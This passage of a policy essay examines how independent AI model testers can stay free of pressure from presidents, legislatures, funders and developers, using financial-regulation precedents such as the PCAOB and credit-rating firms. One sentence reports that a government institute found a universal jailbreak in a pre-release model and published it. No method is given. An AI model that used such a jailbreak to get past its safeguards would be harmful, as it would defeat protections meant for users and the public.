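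FINRA's large membership also protects it. It has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can survive losing almost any one of them, and small brokers often disagree with large ones. Only six companies signed the White House pact. If they shared an AI body's costs equally, each would pay a sixth of its budget, and they might all want faster and more lenient tests.

The White House plan could add a useful counterweight to AI companies. According to Claims Journal, it would let both Wall Street firms and AI companies help set standards. Banks fear cyberattacks and would gain from strict tests of AI models' hacking ability. But they would have less reason to care about other dangers, and many are large customers of the AI companies.

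FINRA can also miss serious wrongdoing. Its own 2009 review found that it had failed to act on repeated warnings about Allen Stanford, who ran a fraud of about $7 billion. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC reviewed the decision, because a private body probably can't use so much government power on its own. An industry-run AI body that could block a release would face the same objection. A federal official would probably need to make the final decision, and that official would work for the president.

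### When the company being judged pays the judge

Credit-rating firms show what can go wrong if developers hire their own auditors. Until around 1970, investors paid firms such as Moody's to judge how likely borrowers were to repay, but then the borrowers began to pay instead. A bank selling mortgage securities could ask several rating firms for a preliminary opinion and hire the one whose opinion was most favorable. A few large banks supplied much of this business, so a strict rating could lose a firm many future sales.

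In 2006 Moody's gave its highest grade to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. It later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities given that grade that year, according to the official American inquiry into the financial crisis. Bad models of house prices also contributed to the failure, but rating firms had little reason to look for the flaws because the securities' issuers paid them.

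When developers can shop for a good audit result, it does harm even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each of three auditors has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and their mistakes are unrelated. If someone other than the developer assigns one auditor, the model has a 20% chance of passing. If the developer can consult all three and publish only the best result, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

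There is good evidence that changing how auditors are hired can make their reports more accurate. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and three other economists assigned pollution auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Pollution is also easier to measure than whether an AI model will deceive people.

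The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse would use two of the same ideas, neutral assignment and pooled money. Its weakness is that participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a harsh auditor can stay out and hire a friendlier one unless a law or large customer requires it to use the clearinghouse.

Congress considered this idea in 2010, when the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign rating firms to certain securities. The final law required the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never created the board.

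### The audit regulator that Congress tried to abolish

Company auditing offers another model. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect auditors, though companies still choose and pay them.

The PCAOB's funding is its best feature. Publicly traded companies pay it a compulsory fee roughly in proportion to their market value, while the audit firms it inspects contribute very little. None of the thousands of payers can withhold the money to punish the board for a harsh inspection. The board also doesn't need an annual appropriation from Congress.

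The PCAOB is much less protected from politicians. The SEC appoints its five members and approves its budget and rules. The members serve staggered five-year terms, but in 2010 the Supreme Court struck down their protection from removal. The last three changes of party in the White House each led to a new chair. In 2017 the SEC chose an entirely new board, in 2021 it dismissed the chair, and in July 2025 the next chair resigned at the request of the SEC's new head.

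The PCAOB had narrowly escaped abolition a few weeks earlier. House Republicans had put a clause in Trump's tax and spending bill that would have closed the board and moved its work to the SEC. The House passed the bill by one vote in May 2025. The Senate parliamentarian then decided that the clause had too little to do with the budget to pass by a simple majority. The clause would have needed 60 votes, and Republicans held 53 seats, so they dropped it.

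Investor groups had defended the PCAOB, but Senate rules probably saved it. If Republicans had held 60 seats, or been willing to overrule the Senate parliamentarian, the board might have closed despite its separate funding. Because the board was funded by fees, its opponents could not quietly cut its money in the yearly budget and had to try to change the law in public.

Independent funding did not protect the PCAOB from the firms it inspected either. Between 2015 and 2017, former PCAOB employees working at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. An employee still at the PCAOB, who wanted a job at KPMG, supplied some of the information. KPMG later paid a $50 million penalty. An AI tester that recruits from a handful of developers and loses staff to them faces a similar danger.

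### Four shocks

The table shows the damage each AI proposal would probably suffer if one of its supporters turned against it. It assumes that Congress has not added a power to compel access or a duty to publish.

| Proposal | Hostile president | Hostile legislature | Developer withdraws access | Funder withdraws money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI centre in law | Severe: replaces the director and holds back reports | Severe: can cut the budget in a yearly vote | Severe for that developer's unreleased models | Severe: Congress is the only large funder |
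| Industry-funded standards body | Moderate to severe: acts through the supervising agency | Moderate: can remove its powers but not its private income | Severe until membership is compulsory | Severe: a few companies supply the money |
| Clearinghouse | Severe: controls who assigns auditors | Severe: can repeal its mandate | Severe: the developer opts out | Severe: the fees are voluntary |
| Endowed institute | Mild: can investigate it or threaten its tax status | Mild to moderate: can tax or investigate it | None | Mild once the donors have paid |
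| Private auditors | Moderate: can press the developers that hire them | Moderate: can override state duties but not European ones | Severe unless a law compels access | Severe: the developer is the client |

Putting the US AI centre into law would do least to fix the problems it has had under Trump. An ordinary statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but it wouldn't stop a commerce secretary from choosing the director or delaying reports. Obernolte's bill would be more useful if it set publication dates and gave the centre a right to see models. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes another design, a federally funded research centre attached to the Commerce Department. Outside contractors normally run such centres, which can pay more than the civil service. Higher pay would help with hiring, but the department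 would still be the main client.

A president could also misuse the clearinghouse. After the *Slaughter* ruling, he could probably dismiss its leaders, and their replacements could send lenient auditors to a company he favours and strict ones to a company he dislikes. This would be hard to detect because each auditor might be honest. Assigning auditors by a published lottery would remove most of this power, but only a few hundred people do this work, so conflicts of interest would complicate the lottery.

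The pact on private auditors already has political supervisors. Trump said about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the White House Task Force for Super Intelligence, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Clayton led the SEC when it replaced every member of the PCAOB in 2017. The auditors won't work for him, but the companies that hire them want export licences and contracts from the government.

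Gadinis thinks a private standards board would be safer than an agency. His model is the board that writes international accounting rules. In 2001 reformers separated it from the accounting profession. Its members gave up their links to firms, and a foundation they didn't control paid their salaries. Since 2009, public regulators have had the power to veto appointments to the board, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

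The American equivalent, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, was vulnerable to pressure from Congress. During the financial crisis, banks complained that accounting rules forced them to report huge losses on assets that nobody wanted to buy. At a hearing on 12 March 2009, members of Congress told the board's chairman to change the rules quickly or they would do it themselves. The board relaxed the rules on 2 April. Some accountants thought the change was sensible, but the timing suggests that legislators can influence a private board without dismissing anyone or cutting its funding.

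Access is the hardest problem for every body that tests models. The PCAOB had a similar problem in China, where the authorities refused for more than a decade to let it fully inspect local audit firms. In 2020 Congress responded with a law to remove Chinese companies from American stock markets if the refusals continued, and the board got full access in 2022. Its own powers had not been enough, but the companies needed American investors and China's government did not want to lose those investors.

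An AI law could work the same way by refusing government contracts, or even permission to sell in the United States, to a developer that shut out the testers. Hassabis's plan would eventually do something like this. But while participation is voluntary, a developer could leave just before a damaging test, when access matters most. Nguyen and colleagues suggest tying money to access in multi-year agreements that also cover models companies use only internally. A developer could then not quietly cut off one while still advertising the other, and customers would at least notice if it broke the whole agreement.

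Wallsten's institute would avoid this problem by not testing models. Its scholars could say whether a company had weakened its safety policy, but not whether its new model could break into a hospital's network. It would be the hardest of the five to silence, partly because developers and governments would have the least to fear from it.

### Escaping politicians can mean depending on companies

Moving a tester out of government protects it from dismissals and budget votes, but somebody else then has to pay for it. AI developers have the most obvious reason to do so and the most money, and they also control access to their models. A developer that disliked a private auditor's findings could withdraw funding and access on the same day, whereas a hostile president would first have to persuade or threaten the developer to do so.

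This danger is greater for small organisations. Many of the groups that assess AI models are small enough to depend directly on the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press. An auditor with three clients and a staff of twenty knows that a harsh report could lose it a client, even if nobody threatens it.

The political and commercial risks can also combine. Suppose a president wants good news about American AI before an election and a developer wants to launch a product. An auditor outside government would still depend on both if the developer chose it and the White House supervised it, and it would have no powerful ally if it objected.

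Compulsory fees make a tester less dependent on companies but more dependent on politicians, because Congress can repeal a fee that companies are legally required to pay. The PCAOB shows that this can still be worthwhile. Congress has to vote publicly to repeal a fee, while a client can drop an auditor privately by letting a contract expire.

AI oversight could use the same separation between those who pay and those who are inspected. Congress could charge developers for a body that inspects AI auditors, much as listed companies pay for the inspection of accounting firms. Developers would still dislike strict auditors, but they would have little reason to use their fees to influence the inspectors. To fund direct testing of models, Congress would do better to charge a small fee to the many businesses that buy AI services. Those businesses want to know about dangerous products, and no single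 one could cut off the tester's funding, though they would probably object to another tax.

Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work instead. Neutral funding, with nothing from AI companies, would cover the standards that define "safe" and "tested". Companies would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest research groups would run the tests. This looks better than giving all three jobs to one industry-funded body, because a company that paid for the tools could not easily change the pass mark. The plan still needs someone to supply the neutral funding every year.

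Donors could fund an AI oversight body, but Wallsten points out that founders have the most influence at the start, when they choose the board and the research questions. An irrevocable gift stops donors from interfering later, but it leaves those first choices in place. Many of the people rich enough to endow an AI institute also own shares in AI companies or hold strong views about the technology. Several donors with different interests would be safer than one.

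A private institute can also be closed by the institution that hosts it. Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024. In Wallsten's account, the institute's work and funding had not failed, but it no longer fitted the way the university managed departments. Wallsten would therefore give the new institute its own board and keep it out of universities, and would also place it far from Washington.

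Some political groups want government involved in AI oversight and trust politicians more than companies to write the rules. In September the advocacy group ARI (2026), with Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Institute for Family Studies and others, asked the Senate for safety standards set by government and compulsory independent audits, and asked it not to remove strong state laws. But a compulsory audit is only as independent as the arrangement for hiring the auditor, so these groups would still have to choose who assigns and pays the auditors.

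### Would several testers be harder to silence?

If each arrangement has a weak point, a country might use several at once. A president who delayed a report from the US AI centre could not delay one from a private auditor in the same way, and neither he nor Congress could dismiss the head of a foreign institute. Britain's AI Security Institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch, found a universal jailbreak (a method of getting past a model's safeguards on almost any subject) and, as Gadinis notes, published the result. American officials would have found it hard to suppress that finding, though they might have had little reason to try.

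Having several testers helps much less if one person can silence them all. Suppose each of three testers has a 50% chance of keeping quiet about an embarrassing result. If they decide independently, there is a 12.5% chance that all three keep quiet. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that a single order silences all three, and they otherwise decide independently. If each tester's total chance of keeping quiet is still 50%, the chance that nobody publishes rises to about 32%.

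The White House came close to giving such an order when it asked to review new models before the British institute. The rating firms had a similar weakness before 2008. Investors could compare three large firms, but the same banks paid all three, so a second opinion added less than it seemed to.

Having testers who depend on different people therefore matters more than having many testers. A British institute paid by Parliament, an American centre paid by Congress and an auditor paid through a lottery would have different funders, but all three would still need the same developer's permission to test an unreleased model. METR, a non-profit evaluator, got a month with unreleased models at four labs in the spring of 2026. Companies will therefore sometimes admit outsiders, but they can also stop doing so.

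More testers will also produce more disagreements. If three testers each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly calling a safe model dangerous, there is about a 27% chance that at least one of them will, and the model's critics will quote that one. A partisan can also pick the most convenient of several sound reports. DeepSeek's V4, for example, came much closer to the American models on the tests DeepSeek chose than on the US AI centre's tests.

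If companies can choose which tester counts, they may pick the most lenient. In 2007 Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, changed its legal form to come under a bank regulator reputed to be easier to deal with. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year. To prevent AI developers from choosing the most lenient tester, a law could require them to accept every recognised tester, or let somebody else choose.

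Wallsten discusses the wider argument for overlapping bodies, which draws on Elinor Ostrom's research into how communities manage shared resources. Ostrom found that partly independent institutions could often do better than one central authority, but they needed common principles. Wallsten argues that people working on AI do not yet agree on what "safety" means. He would start with one strong research institute because there are too few good people to staff a dozen. That is a reasonable argument for concentrating research, but it is less persuasive for testing, because a second team can find the first one's mistakes.

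If testers used some of the same questions, settings and scoring rules, readers could tell whether two testers disagreed about the model or had measured different things. But each tester should also keep some methods of its own, because a flaw in a shared test would mislead all of them.

Secrecy is harder to manage. Each additional tester with early access gives spies another place to steal a model's secrets or details of an attack. Nguyen and colleagues expect a body with access to all the leading labs to become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. They recommend agreeing in advance on three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details of dangerous abilities. Allied governments would also have seats on the body. Without seats, they might be reluctant to accept its verdicts, but each seat would give more people access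 to its secrets.

The three levels would also need an outside check, because an official could hide an embarrassing rating by calling it a dangerous detail. A public list of tests would at least show that a result was missing.

Overlapping oversight works best after a model goes on sale. A government or developer can keep outsiders from testing an unreleased model, but anyone who can buy access to a released one can test it, unless the company's terms or a court forbid it. Universities, customers and foreign institutes can check one another's results. But their tests come too late to prevent the release, and they may discover a danger only after criminals have had the same chance to find it.
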